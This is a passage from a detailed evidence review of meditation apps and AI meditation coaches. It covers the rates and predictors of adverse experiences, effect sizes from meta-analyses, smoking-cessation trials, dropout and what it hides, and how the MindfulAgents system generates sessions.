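Participants in the reassuring app studies meditated very little. Beloborodova and colleagues' students averaged 3.76 hours over two weeks, and the adults averaged 1.27 hours over four weeks, or less than three minutes a day. Participants in Britton and colleagues' study of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy averaged over 32 hours during the course and about 26 more in the three months after it. In that study, people who practiced more had more adverse experiences. Beloborodova and colleagues found no such link among the students, but the students' practice times may have differed by too few hours to reveal one.

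The researchers also excluded some of the people they most needed to study. The student sample left out people with severe depression, and the adult sample left out anyone with a history of psychosis or mania and anyone with serious alcohol or drug problems. These exclusions were a sensible way to protect participants, but an app that anyone can download will reach all of these people. In *Negative effects of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy*, Niemi, Michalak and colleagues (2026) say there is no good evidence comparing the negative effects of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy with those of other psychotherapies for difficult-to-treat depression. They plan to pool data from individual patients to make that comparison.

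These studies could also miss rare harms. If meditation triggered a psychotic episode in one user in 2,000, a study of 711 people would probably not include any cases, but an app with a million users would cause 500. Simonsson and colleagues had a far larger sample, but they asked about one session and stopped measuring as soon as it ended.

The content of the sessions matters too. Simonsson and colleagues tested mindfulness, self-compassion and gratitude, none of which involves taking apart one's sense of self. The Healthy Minds Program includes an insight module, but the adults meditated for 1.27 hours on average, so many of them probably did little of it. A coach that teaches detachment might rely much more on insight practice.

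All the app studies also used recordings that people had written and checked in advance. A language model that composes a session for one user might detect that the user is struggling and suggest stopping, or it might tell a frightened user to stay with the fear for another 20 minutes. Trials of fixed recordings can't show which would happen more often.

The reassuring evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Simon Goldberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison co-authored the papers by Beloborodova and colleagues and by Simonsson and colleagues, the study of mindfulness-based stress reduction, and all three digital waitlist trials. Many of these studies tested an app with close links to his university. Goldberg has also studied the harms of meditation, and led the survey in which a tenth of meditators reported impairment. Still, a replication by researchers with no connection to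 the app would be very useful.

### Who reports the most adverse experiences

Beloborodova and colleagues tested whether people's answers before the programme predicted how often they later reported adverse experiences. The table gives the odds ratio for each one-standard-deviation increase in the trait.

| Trait before the programme | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 2.40 | 1.41 (not significant) |
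| Anxiety | 2.13 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Loneliness | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Experiential avoidance | 2.49 | Not measured |
| Perceived barriers to meditation | 1.23 (not significant) | 1.47 |

Experiential avoidance, the habit of suppressing or avoiding unwanted thoughts and feelings, was the best predictor among the students. This makes some sense, since meditation involves facing what people usually avoid. Perceived barriers include doubting that meditation works and not knowing how to do it. Loneliness was the only trait that predicted more frequent adverse experiences in both samples. This is a concern for anyone building an AI coach, because lonely people may be especially drawn to a system that is always available to talk.

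Beloborodova and colleagues cite a study of two mindfulness programmes for depression, in which childhood trauma and mild symptoms of post-traumatic stress predicted adverse effects and worse outcomes. Simonsson and colleagues cite surveys that link adverse experiences to existing mental illness, trauma, retreat attendance and meditation app use. It is hard to tell from surveys like these how much of the risk comes from retreats themselves and how much from the kind of people who attend them.

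In their own trial, Simonsson and colleagues found that the best predictors of distress were negative mood, anxiety, depression, being transgender, being Black and having experienced discrimination. But they fitted their model to all participants, including those who used the internet instead of meditating, so it predicts who will feel distressed during a short task, whether or not that task is meditation.

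This is a problem for most of the research on risk factors. Depressed people report more distress in general, so they will report more of it while meditating even if meditation has no effect on them. To show that meditation is more dangerous for depressed people, researchers must show that it adds more distress for them than for others, as Montero-Marin and colleagues tried to do for high-risk pupils. But Baer and colleagues report in *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* that people with severe symptoms or a history of trauma can benefit from mindfulness courses, and that some may benefit more than people without such problems. Turning them all away could therefore also do harm.

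The measure researchers choose also affects who seems to be at risk. In both of Beloborodova and colleagues' samples, the most anxious people were less likely to show a clinically significant rise in anxiety. The researchers attributed this to a ceiling effect, in which people who already score high have little room to score higher. An AI coach that checked only for rising scores might miss the users who were worst off when they started.

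### What a screening questionnaire could achieve

Simonsson and colleagues' model had an area under the curve of 0.73. This means that 73% of the time, a randomly chosen person who became distressed would have a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. That is clearly better than chance, but most warnings would be false alarms because distress is uncommon.

Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose 10,000 people fill in a questionnaire before a short session, and 4.1% of them, or 410 people, will have a distressing experience. Suppose also that the questionnaire has a sensitivity of 68%, meaning that it flags 68% of those who will be distressed, and a specificity of 65%, meaning that it clears 65% of those who won't. (Simonsson and colleagues don't report these two values. They are assumptions that roughly fit a model of this quality.)

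- Of the 410 people who will be distressed, the questionnaire flags 279 and misses 131.
- Of the 9,590 who won't be, it clears about 6,233 and wrongly flags about 3,357.

The questionnaire flags 3,636 people, and 279 of them (about one in 13) go on to have a distressing experience. Among the people it doesn't flag, the rate is about one in 49, so a flag is somewhat informative. But the questionnaire flags more than a third of all users and still misses almost a third of those who will be distressed.

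The model could well perform worse in practice, because nobody has tested it on a new group of people. An ordinary ten minutes online would probably have distressed many of the 279. A flag like this might justify a shorter session or an extra question about how the user is feeling, but it is far too inaccurate to justify refusing someone access.

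## Do digital meditation programmes work, and do they reduce craving?

Digital meditation programmes make people slightly less depressed, anxious and stressed on average, at least for a few weeks. The benefit looks smaller when researchers compare a programme with another activity rather than a waitlist. There is much less evidence on craving. In one trial, smokers who used a mindfulness app had more smoke-free days than a control group, but in another, app users were no more likely than the control group to quit. The main reviews of digital programmes don't cover whether the programmes weaken people's goals in general.

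### The size of the benefit

Researchers usually report the benefit as a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary from person to person). By convention, an effect of 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

*The efficacy of mindfulness apps on symptoms of depression and anxiety* (Linardon, Messer and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 randomised trials, a third of which tested Headspace. The apps had an effect size of 0.24 on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. A broader meta-analysis, *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing and mental health* (Gordon, Kemp and colleagues, 2026), covers 147 trials with 26,391 participants and includes websites and video calls as well as apps. About half the trials tested mindfulness programmes, and most of the rest tested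 acceptance and commitment therapy.

The table shows the effects by type of control group. The waitlist columns include a few groups that got no programme but weren't on a waitlist, and Gordon and colleagues also put sham programmes in this category.

| Outcome | Linardon and colleagues: waitlist | Linardon and colleagues: active control | Gordon and colleagues: waitlist | Gordon and colleagues: active control |
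|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Stress | Not pooled | Not pooled | 0.52 | 0.30 |

For mindfulness apps alone, Gál, Ștefan and Cristea (2021) found an effect on stress of 0.46 across 15 comparisons, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.68.

The two meta-analyses found roughly similar effects against active controls but different effects against waitlists. Gordon and colleagues found significantly smaller effects on depression and anxiety when the control group was active. Linardon and colleagues found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant, perhaps because they counted usual care and information resources as active controls, along with music and placebo apps. Someone given a web page about stress probably doesn't expect it to help as much as a meditation course.

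The active-control figures are a better measure of what meditation itself adds, because waitlist comparisons also include the benefits of doing something every day and expecting to feel better. The waitlist figures are still relevant to people who would otherwise do nothing, since those benefits count for them too.

Human guidance explains little of the benefit straight after a programme. More than half of the programmes that Gordon and colleagues reviewed included some human guidance, but the unguided ones had nearly the same immediate effects (0.42 on depression, against 0.47 with guidance). Within the next three months, guided programmes did better on depression, with an effect of 0.49 against 0.28 for unguided ones.

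Effects vary a lot between trials. Gordon and colleagues estimate that the true effect on depression in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.21, a small harm, to 1.10. They rated only three of the 147 trials as at low risk of bias. Linardon and colleagues found that only four of their 45 trials met all five of their quality criteria, although the effect on depression was no smaller in the better trials.

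It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In Gordon and colleagues' data, the effect on depression was 0.38 up to three months after the programme and 0.30 at three to six months. After six months it was 0.08, but only five trials measured it that late, and that estimate is very uncertain. *Effects of Self-Guided Digital Mindfulness Interventions on the Mental Health of Health Care Workers* (2026) reports lower stress straight after the programmes and no detectable benefit 4 to 12 weeks later.

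Meditation may not be the most useful component of a mental health app. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, compared the components of apps in 169 trials. Mindfulness was among the most common, but desensitisation, stimulus control and activity scheduling had the strongest links with improvement. Activity scheduling means planning things to do, which is nearly the opposite of wanting less. However, the analysis compared apps across different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain these links.

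### What a small effect means for a user

Both meta-analyses found an effect of 0.20 on depression against active controls. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got the app ends up less depressed than about 58% of the people who got the other activity. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect size of 0.20 is two points. In the MYRIAD school trial, researchers dismissed a slightly smaller disadvantage for high-risk pupils as clinically irrelevant, so advertising a benefit of this size as important would be inconsistent.

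Linardon and colleagues express their overall effect on depression as a number needed to treat of 13.57, meaning that about 14 people have to get the app for one more person to improve. This number depends on how many people would have improved anyway. The published figure matches a standard conversion in which 20% of the control group improves, so that about 27% of the app group does. If 50% would improve anyway, the same effect raises the share to about 59%, and the number needed to treat falls to between 10 and 11. In both cases, most users who improve would have improved without the app.

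The benefit to individual users can differ greatly from the average, and even a small benefit may be worthwhile if the programme costs almost nothing. But an AI coach can't determine which users it has helped by tracking their scores.

### A Healthy Minds trial and a Headspace trial

In their trial of the Healthy Minds Program, Goldberg and colleagues assigned 343 adults either to a waitlist or to one of two eight-week versions of the app. Both began with four weeks of mindfulness. One then moved to practices meant to build kindness and gratitude, and the other to insight practices.

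The app reduced distress, a combined score for depression, anxiety and stress, by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the waitlist. Among the 158 people who completed the final distress questionnaires, 70% of app users improved by a meaningful amount, compared with 49% of the waitlist. Distress got meaningfully worse for 3% of app users and 16% of the waitlist.

These are good results for very little meditation. Half of the people assigned to the app meditated for 26 minutes or less in total over the eight weeks, and about a quarter never downloaded it. Those who answered the final questionnaires had probably practised more than that. The app's lessons and people's expectations may account for some of the benefit. People who used the app on more days improved more, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

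Goldberg and colleagues expected the kindness and insight practices to have different effects but found no differences. Fewer than a third of the people assigned to the app reached those practices, so the trial provides little evidence about insight practice.

In *App-based mindfulness meditation reduces stress in novice meditators*, Zawadzki, Torok and colleagues (2025) followed stress much more closely. They assigned 138 employees of a Californian university to ten minutes of Headspace a day or to a waitlist. Before the programme and in weeks 2, 5 and 8, participants received phone prompts five times a day, for four days, to report how stressed they were at that moment. The resulting 6,260 observations didn't rely on participants' memory of the past month.

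The table shows how stress changed from its starting level, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Headspace column comes from adding two of the published estimates.

| Week | Waitlist | Headspace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.43 | −0.09 | −0.52 |
| 5 | +0.85 | −0.41 | −1.26 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

Most of the difference came from the waitlist getting more stressed. After eight weeks, the Headspace group was about as stressed as when it started. One explanation is that work got harder and the app protected people from the strain. Another is that waiting made people feel worse, since the researchers had asked the waitlist group to avoid yoga and meditation for four months. (Linardon and colleagues checked for this pattern across many trials and found that worsening in control groups didn't explain the benefit of apps in general.)

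The difference halved between weeks 5 and 8. Zawadzki and colleagues suggest that some people felt better and stopped meditating, or finished the introductory course and didn't know what to do next. They couldn't check, because a technical fault left them without reliable records of who was using the app.

The Headspace group's advantage on rumination and worry lasted better, at 0.76 points in week 5 and 0.81 in week 8. Participants seem to have spent less time going over their troubles, but there was no significant effect on how stressful they found particular events.

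### Do people become more detached?

A programme could reduce stress without making anyone more detached, but some researchers have measured detachment more directly. In the Healthy Minds trial, the largest gain was in defusion, the ability to step back from one's thoughts and feelings, which increased by 0.41 standard deviations more than in the waitlist group.

Macrynikola, Mir and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of mindfulness apps on psychological processes of change*, reviewed 28 trials that measured such skills. App users tended to do better than control groups on defusion, attention and repetitive negative thinking. Results were mixed for acceptance and for nonreactivity (letting thoughts and feelings come and go without reacting to them). App users did better in 65% of comparisons with groups given no alternative activity, but in only 30% of comparisons with groups given one.

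A small trial suggests why active controls matter. Walsh, Saab and Farb (2019), in *Effects of a Mindfulness Meditation App on Subjective Well-Being*, gave 86 students either a meditation app or the puzzle game 2048 for three weeks, and told both groups that their app might promote wellbeing. Scores for awareness and acceptance rose in both groups. Acceptance rose somewhat more among the meditators, but not by enough to rule out chance.

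People who expected to benefit probably answered the questions differently the second time, since sliding numbered tiles around a grid is unlikely to teach anyone to accept their feelings. The meditators did improve more than the tile players on a behavioural test of attention, where expectations probably matter less.

Gordon and colleagues' figures for psychological flexibility show the same problem on a larger scale. Psychological flexibility is the ability to stay in contact with unpleasant thoughts and feelings while doing what one values. Digital programmes raised it by 0.47 compared with waitlists, but by only 0.05 compared with active controls, which is consistent with no effect. The comparison with active controls comes from 11 trials, so a modest benefit is still possible. But developers would need better evidence than a rise in questionnaire scores to show that an app makes people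 more detached.

### Noticing an urge without acting on it

Meditation might help with craving by breaking its link to behaviour. Black and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Effect of a mindfulness training app on a cigarette quit attempt*, illustrate the proposed mechanism with an itch. Someone who is meditating notices the itch, doesn't scratch, and watches it fade. After many repetitions, an itch becomes less likely to make them scratch.

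A smoker can do the same with the urge to smoke. They notice the tightness in the throat or the restless hands, and wait for the urge to pass without lighting a cigarette. Some therapists call this "urge surfing". If it works, the smoker may smoke less even if the cravings stay as frequent and strong as before.

Craving to Quit, an app for smokers, teaches this skill in 22 short daily lessons, with a quit date on day 21. *HIV patients' perceptions of a potential multi-component mindfulness-based smoking cessation smartphone application* describes the app's main exercise for cravings, called RAIN. Users recognise a craving, accept it, investigate it, and note what it feels like as it comes and goes. The app also teaches breath awareness, a body scan and loving-kindness practice.

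The app may also weaken the craving itself. *App-Based Mindfulness Training Predicts Reductions in Smoking Behavior by Engaging Reinforcement Learning* explains smoking as a habit maintained by its rewards, and the app's first day includes an exercise in smoking mindfully. If smokers pay close attention to a cigarette and find it less pleasant than expected, cigarettes may lose some of their appeal. The study had no control group, so it can't show that the app caused the reductions in smoking.

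These two explanations make different predictions. If people learn to sit through urges, smoking should fall before craving does, or craving should not fall at all. If cigarettes become less appealing, both should fall. To tell which is happening, researchers need to measure craving and smoking separately and repeatedly in the same people.

### Trials with smokers

*A randomized controlled trial of smartphone-based mindfulness training for smoking cessation* (Garrison, Pal and colleagues, 2015) sets out the plan for the main test of Craving to Quit. The control group got an app that asked them to record their smoking and related symptoms but taught no mindfulness. Black and Kirkpatrick summarise the results, which were published in 2020. After six months, 10% of the mindfulness group and 12% of the control group had gone a week without smoking, and the difference was not significant. Both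 groups smoked fewer cigarettes a day than before.

After six months, the app had helped no more people quit than keeping a record had, even if it weakened the link between craving and smoking. Without the control group, the fall in cigarettes smoked would have looked like an effect of mindfulness.

Black and Kirkpatrick's own trial was more encouraging. They assigned 213 daily smokers in California to ordinary Headspace sessions, which don't mention smoking, or to recorded TED talks. Both groups listened for ten minutes twice a day for two weeks and then tried to quit. The researchers also told the TED group to bring their attention back whenever it drifted, which makes this an unusually demanding comparison.

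Over the next 28 days, the odds that a given day was smoke-free were twice as high in the Headspace group, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 (almost no difference) to 3.87. Each week, 22% to 28% of the Headspace group didn't smoke at all, compared with 18% to 20% of the control group. By the fourth week, that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Among people who were still smoking, the Headspace group averaged 4.95 cigarettes a day and the control group 5.69. This comparison is weaker because it leaves out everyone who quit, so the remaining smokers in the two groups may no longer have been alike. Black and Kirkpatrick also paid participants $2.50 per session, so ordinary users would probably practise less.

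The two trials don't necessarily conflict. Headspace may have helped people through the first weeks after quitting, and that benefit could easily have disappeared within six months. The trials also used different apps and control groups.

Courses with a live teacher might do better. Black and Kirkpatrick describe a trial in which 31% of smokers who took a four-week group mindfulness course had not smoked in the week before the four-month follow-up, compared with 6% of those who took a standard course. But they also cite a Cochrane review that reported low confidence in the effect of mindfulness on quitting.

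In *Using SmartQuit®, an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Smartphone application, to reduce smoking* (Singh, Starkey and Sargisson, 2017), ten smokers in New Zealand counted their cravings and their cigarettes before and after using an app that teaches people to accept cravings without acting on them. Counting both could distinguish a change in craving from a change in smoking. The participants smoked significantly less afterwards. This result is a reason to run a larger trial, but with ten people and no control group, it isn't evidence that the app works.

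### Food cravings

The two large meta-analyses estimate the effects of digital programmes on depression and anxiety, but not on food cravings or eating. Results from smokers may not apply to eating, because smokers can aim to quit entirely and researchers can count the cigarettes they smoke. Everyone has to eat, so a good trial would need to distinguish eating because of a craving from eating because of hunger, and people may not know which one made them eat.

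Learning to notice an urge without acting on it could also harm some people. Someone with anorexia may already be too good at doing this with the urge to eat. A coach that taught the same exercise to everyone who mentioned food would help some users hurt themselves.

### Cravings, actions and goals

For a coach meant to reduce desire, "it worked" could mean at least three things:

- *Fewer or weaker cravings.* A smoker feels the urge less often or less strongly. Researchers can ask people about this, and some have done so over short periods. Black and Kirkpatrick cite experiments in which smokers who hadn't smoked for a while had weaker cravings during a stressful task if they had just meditated for seven minutes. That doesn't show that months of practice make cravings rarer.
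- *Less action on cravings.* The smoker feels the urge and doesn't light up. Cigarette counts measure behaviour, and the trials of apps have produced one mildly positive result and one null result. A count alone doesn't show whether the person resisted their cravings or simply had fewer of them.
- *Weaker goals in general.* The smoker also cares less about their work, their friends or getting fit. The Healthy Minds trial measured distress, rumination, compassion and several other traits, but not how strongly people wanted anything. Gordon and colleagues pool results on wellbeing and quality of life, and a change in either could go with stronger goals or weaker ones.

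Good results of one kind are therefore weak evidence about the others. If the accountant stops checking her email at midnight for news of the promotion, she might have fewer urges to check, she might have learned to let them pass, or she might have stopped caring about the job. The app trials so far would not distinguish between these cases.

The smoking trials are also a special case because the participants wanted to quit. Black and Kirkpatrick admitted only people who were willing to try quitting. Letting an urge pass helps these people do what they already want to do. A coach that weakened every desire equally might weaken the desire to quit along with the desire to smoke.

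## Why do most users stop, and what does that hide?

Most people who download a meditation app stop using it within a week or two, and researchers rarely find out why. They usually seem to stop for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or exercises that don't help, but some stop because meditation upsets them. Studies that collect data only from people who continue can therefore overstate a programme's benefits and miss some of its harms. Stopping also protects people from a practice that doesn't suit them, so an AI coach that is good at keeping its users could weaken that protection.

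### Leaving the study and leaving the app

*Attrition* is the loss of participants from a study's measurements. *Disengagement* means that someone stops using a programme. If the accountant joins a trial of a meditation app and stops meditating after four days, but fills in the final questionnaire, she has disengaged without adding to attrition. She would add to attrition without disengaging if she meditated every day but ignored the final questionnaire.

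The figures that people quote for "dropout" mix the two.

| Setting | What researchers counted | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| In-person mindfulness courses | Attrition | 13–20% |
| Trials of meditation apps lasting 10 days to 12 weeks | Attrition | About 42% |
| Ordinary use of meditation apps, after one week | Disengagement | About 90% |
| Ordinary use of meditation apps, after two weeks | Disengagement | Up to 94% |

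The range for in-person courses and the one-week figure come from *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*, and the other two figures come from Adams and colleagues. Dropout in trials means not completing a questionnaire, while in app analytics it means not opening the app, so the jump from 42% to 90% doesn't show that trial participants are much more persistent. Researchers also often pay trial participants. Beloborodova and colleagues offered their adult participants up to $125 for completing surveys.

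All of these averages are rough. *Attrition Rates in Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Chronic Pain* puts attrition at 30.1%, well above the usual range for courses. The 42% figure may be too high for apps. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, cite an earlier review of smartphone programmes for mental health that found attrition of 24.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 35.5% in longer ones.

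*Evaluating Theory-Driven Messaging to Overcome the Barriers to Meditation* cites an analysis of ordinary use of 29 meditation apps. The median app kept just under 10% of its users for seven days and about 5% for 30 days. The 90% and 94% figures probably come from the same analysis, so they don't confirm it independently.

### What users of one app did in their first month

The Medito study followed 668 people in 30 countries for 30 days after they downloaded Medito, a free app from a non-profit foundation. The researchers had the app's own logs, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories. When they signed up, the median user planned to meditate for 300 minutes that month. The median user actually meditated for 16 minutes, and at least a quarter had no completed session on record. (A technical fault affected the records for part of the study, but the researchers think it made little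 difference.)

The share of users who opened the app fell from 27.7% on day 7 to 18.9% on day 14 and 16.3% on day 30. These rates are higher than the industry figures, perhaps because everyone in the study had been interested enough to answer a long survey on their first day.

Someone who doesn't open Medito on day 14 hasn't necessarily quit. The published figures imply that about a third of users opened it again 12 or more days after their first visit, so the daily figures overstate how many people had left for good.

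Adams and colleagues surveyed 536 people who had used a meditation app in the past six months. Their screening had already excluded most people who had lost interest. Of the 6,137 people who completed it, 4,343 couldn't show that they had access to an app. The median respondent reported about three sessions a month, but a quarter reported more than 11. Average use is therefore a poor guide to the minority who practise a lot, and who may be more exposed to any harm that depends on the amount of practice.

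### A trial that lost most of its meditators

Wu, De Alwis and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Guided Mobile Mindfulness Intervention Embedded in Daily Routines*, randomly assigned 686 adults with mild to moderate distress to four groups for 21 days. One group did a single 15-minute guided practice each day. Another did three five-minute practices tied to routines such as commuting or eating. A third got lessons about mindfulness without guided practice, and the fourth was placed on a waitlist.

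| Group | No data at the end | Completed at least 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| One long practice a day | 62.8% | 59.3% |
| Three short practices a day | 57.0% | 65.1% |
| Lessons only | 31.0% | 71.3% |
| Waitlist | 28.1% | Not applicable |

In the long-practice group, 102 people completed at least ten days, but only 64 answered the final questionnaire. So at least 38 people used the programme for ten days or more and didn't answer it. The same subtraction gives at least 38 people in the short-practice group. Many of the participants missing from the final results had therefore really tried the programme.

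The missing data could greatly affect the results. At the end, the long-practice group averaged 6.78 on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, and the waitlist averaged 9.68, a difference of 2.9 points. The researchers estimated the missing scores from the available data. If instead nobody with missing data had changed since the start, when the two groups averaged 9.84 and 10.02, the final averages would be about 8.7 and 9.8, a difference of 1.1 points.

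That assumption may be too pessimistic. Wu, De Alwis and colleagues found no systematic differences at the start between people who stayed and people who left. But people's answers on the first day don't show how they felt when they left. The researchers also report no adverse events, but this is weak evidence of safety because they had no final data for 206 of the 344 people assigned to practise.

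The practice groups lost about twice as many people as the lessons group, even though all the groups had 15 minutes a day to complete. *Overall and Differential Attrition in Mindfulness-Based Interventions* (Lam, Kirvin-Quamme and Goldberg, 2022) treats a gap in attrition between a mindfulness programme and a well-matched alternative as an objective measure of how acceptable people find the programme. By that standard, people found practising less acceptable than learning about it. But the groups differed much less in how many people completed ten days, so something other than dislike of the exercises may have kept the meditators from answering.

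### Do people leave chatbots too?

Jabir and colleagues reviewed 41 randomised trials of conversational agents for mental health and found that, on average, 21.8% of participants in the groups that got an agent dropped out. In trials of up to eight weeks, programmes with mindfulness content lost 30.2% of participants, compared with 8.7% for programmes without it.

This result is weak evidence that mindfulness drives people away, because it compares different trials, which also differed in their participants and methods. The researchers tested about 18 trial features this way, so about one would probably look significant by chance. In longer trials the pattern reversed, with 23.9% attrition for programmes with mindfulness content and 34.4% for the rest, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Two earlier reviews found that mindfulness content made no difference.

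Jabir and colleagues searched for trials in June 2022, and 71% of the agents in those trials followed fixed rules. A current language model can hold a far more natural conversation than a rule-based agent can, so its users might stay longer.

### Why people stop

Few studies ask people why they stopped, and those that do have used very different samples. The most obvious reasons are that people lack time, don't benefit, feel better or feel worse.

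People who stop often cite lack of time. In *Exploring reasons for usage discontinuation in an internet-delivered stress recovery intervention*, a small interview study, five people named a busy life as their first reason for stopping, more than gave any other reason. *Evaluating the Meditation Practices and Barriers to Adopting Mindful Medicine Among Physicians* asked doctors what made meditating difficult, and 70.4% of those who had given it up said they would rather accomplish something else. So "no time" can mean that a person has time but prefers to spend it differently. Only three of the doctors, 1.7% of the sample, thought meditation would harm them.

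The best figures on lack of benefit come from *Uptake of and Motivational Responses to Mental Health-Promoting Practices*, which compared mindfulness exercises with relaxation exercises. Among people in the mindfulness group who gave reasons for not practising, 41.7% said after 26 weeks that they hadn't found the exercises helpful, and 49.3% said so after a year. About 27% had forgotten to do them. Between 3.5% and 4.6% found them too difficult, and some of these people might have found them upsetting.

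There is hardly any evidence on how many people stop because they feel better. Zawadzki and colleagues suggested this explanation when the benefit of Headspace faded in their trial, but couldn't check it. One of the trials that Jabir and colleagues reviewed found more positive emotion among people who left than among those who stayed. That fits the explanation, although cheerful people may have needed the programme less from the start.

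The clearest count of people who left in distress comes from *Audio-Guided Mindfulness Meditation During Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Sessions*, a very small study that gave recorded meditations to 27 patients receiving magnetic brain stimulation for depression. Ten withdrew early. Three of them said their anxiety had increased, one said the recordings made them angry or irritable, and only one blamed the time commitment. These patients were seriously ill and in an unusual setting, so three in ten is not an estimate for app users, but the study shows that distress can be a leading reason for stopping in a vulnerable group.

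Indirect evidence weakly supports this. In the Medito study, people with more psychological distress used the app less, and the researchers suggest that adverse experiences might lead some of them to quit. But the correlation was only −0.14, and depression or anxiety can make any new habit harder to keep. Adams and colleagues found no significant link between mental health and app use after correcting for the number of tests.

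My reading of these figures would be that boredom, forgetfulness and competing plans account for most departures, and distress for a small share.

### How many bad experiences could be missing?

Researchers can calculate limits on the rate of adverse experiences even when users drop out. They get the lowest possible rate by assuming that nobody who left had an adverse experience, and the highest by assuming that everybody who left did. Beloborodova and colleagues calculated the upper limits for their two samples of Healthy Minds Program users, and the lower limits can be calculated from the same numbers.

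| | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 351 | 530 |
| People who answered at the end | 315 | 396 |
| Reported an adverse experience | 88 (27.9%) | 40 (10.1%) |
| Lowest possible rate | 88 of 351 (25.1%) | 40 of 530 (7.5%) |
| Highest possible rate | 124 of 351 (35.3%) | 174 of 530 (32.8%) |

The paper's abstract gives an adult sample of 594, but the body gives 530 at the start and calculates attrition from that number. If 594 people had started, the rate could be at most 238 of 594, or 40.1%.

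Including the people who left would barely change the students' result, but it could more than triple the adults'. The adults' true rate is very unlikely to be near that upper limit, since some people surely left because they were busy. If the adults who left had adverse experiences at three times the rate of those who stayed, the overall rate would be about 15%.

Attrition creates more uncertainty about rarer and more serious outcomes. Twelve of the 396 adults (3%) reported functional impairment. If all 134 missing adults had also been impaired, the rate would be 27.5%, about nine times as high.

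For an ordinary app, the limits are so wide that they are almost useless. Suppose 1,000 people download an app, 50 still use it a month later, and five of those 50 report in an in-app survey that meditation has distressed them. The company could report a rate of 10%. The true rate among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95.5%, and the company could narrow that range only by asking the people who left.

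### Is stopping a loss or a safeguard?

App makers and many researchers treat dropout as a loss of benefit. If meditation would have helped the accountant sleep, but she forgets about it after one session, she is worse off. The Medito study gives this view some support, because the most distressed users, who had the most room to improve, tended to practise least. *Effects of online mindfulness-based interventions (MBIs) on anxiety symptoms in adults* found slightly smaller reductions in anxiety in trials with higher attrition. But that could also mean that people leave programmes that aren't helping them, in which case making them stay would achieve little.

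Stopping can also be a sensible response to a practice that doesn't suit someone. When Beloborodova and colleagues asked students what had helped them with difficult experiences, some said they had paused the practice, slowed down, or got up and done something else. Their replies show that breaks can help, but these students had all stayed in the study long enough to answer, so the replies don't cover what happened to people who quit.

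An unguided app is easy to quit. If a session leaves the accountant feeling unreal, she can close the app and never open it again, without having to explain herself to a teacher or walk out of a silent hall. This may partly explain why apps look fairly safe in trials, since many users stop long before reaching the amount of practice that Britton and colleagues linked to more adverse experiences.

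Stopping is far from complete protection. It can't undo an episode that has already begun, and some of the people Lindahl and colleagues interviewed had symptoms for years. Someone who has become emotionally numb may feel relieved and keep practicing. A person in distress who deletes an app gets no further help from it.

Both views are right about some users. Someone who forgot to meditate probably loses a small benefit, while someone who stopped because of panic may have avoided a larger harm. An app's usage log records both as users who didn't come back.

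### What a persuasive coach could undo

A recorded programme can do little to keep people except send reminders and offer new content. An AI coach could build a relationship with them, and relationships seem to matter for retention. Adams and colleagues found that people who felt a stronger bond with their app used it more, although heavy use may also create the bond. HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 79 trials in which reminders and human support improved engagement. MindfulAgents, which generates meditations with a language model, also increased engagement in tests.

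*Taking the edge off* reports a trial of online mindfulness for people prone to suspicion and paranoia in which nobody dropped out. The researchers credit several things, including regular reminders and plenty of in-person contact, which built trust and let participants raise concerns. It also meant that someone could notice if a participant was getting worse. An AI coach could copy the warmth and the reminders but be much less able to notice when a user is getting worse.

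Suppose the accountant feels cut off from her family after her third session and doesn't open the app the next day. A coach messages her, mentions the promotion, says that difficult feelings are a normal part of learning to meditate, and suggests just five minutes. This message would be good for someone who was bored or discouraged. Beloborodova and colleagues recommend telling beginners to expect some distress, partly so that they can work with it better. But the same message could persuade the accountant to practice for another week after she had sensibly decided to stop.

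An AI coach could keep many distressed users meditating without anyone intending it. In an illustrative case, 900 of an app's 1,000 users would normally leave, 45 of them because meditation distresses them. If a coach persuades half of those 900 to stay, regardless of why they want to leave, it keeps 450 more users, including about 22 whom the practice was distressing. Retention would rise from 10% to 55%, which the app's makers could easily take as proof that the coach was helping.

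## What is known about AI systems that guide meditation?

AI systems can write guided meditations that people like, and at least two such systems have led people to meditate more often. Their safety is much less clear, because the researchers who tested them measured outcomes such as practice, mood and satisfaction, and don't list adverse experiences among them. The closest evidence about serious harm comes from general chatbots, which sometimes seem to encourage delusions, including delusions of spiritual awakening.

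### How MindfulAgents writes a session

MindfulAgents is the best-documented of these systems. Wu and colleagues designed it over five months with four mindfulness experts, each with at least ten years of experience. Their first version was an ordinary language model instructed to act as a meditation coach. It often made things up, and the experts found its language vague.

The finished system has three parts, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The first writes templates in advance. The researchers trained it on scripts and explanations from Unified Mindfulness, a course that the meditation teacher Shinzen Young developed. The experts edited some of its drafts, and a second round of training taught the model to favour their versions over its own. The experts also approved the final templates, which last five, ten or fifteen minutes and cover goals such as sleep or public speaking.

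The second part has a short conversation with the user about their mood, earlier sessions and questions about technique, which the user can skip. The researchers trained this part on more than 30 hours of lessons between teachers and students.

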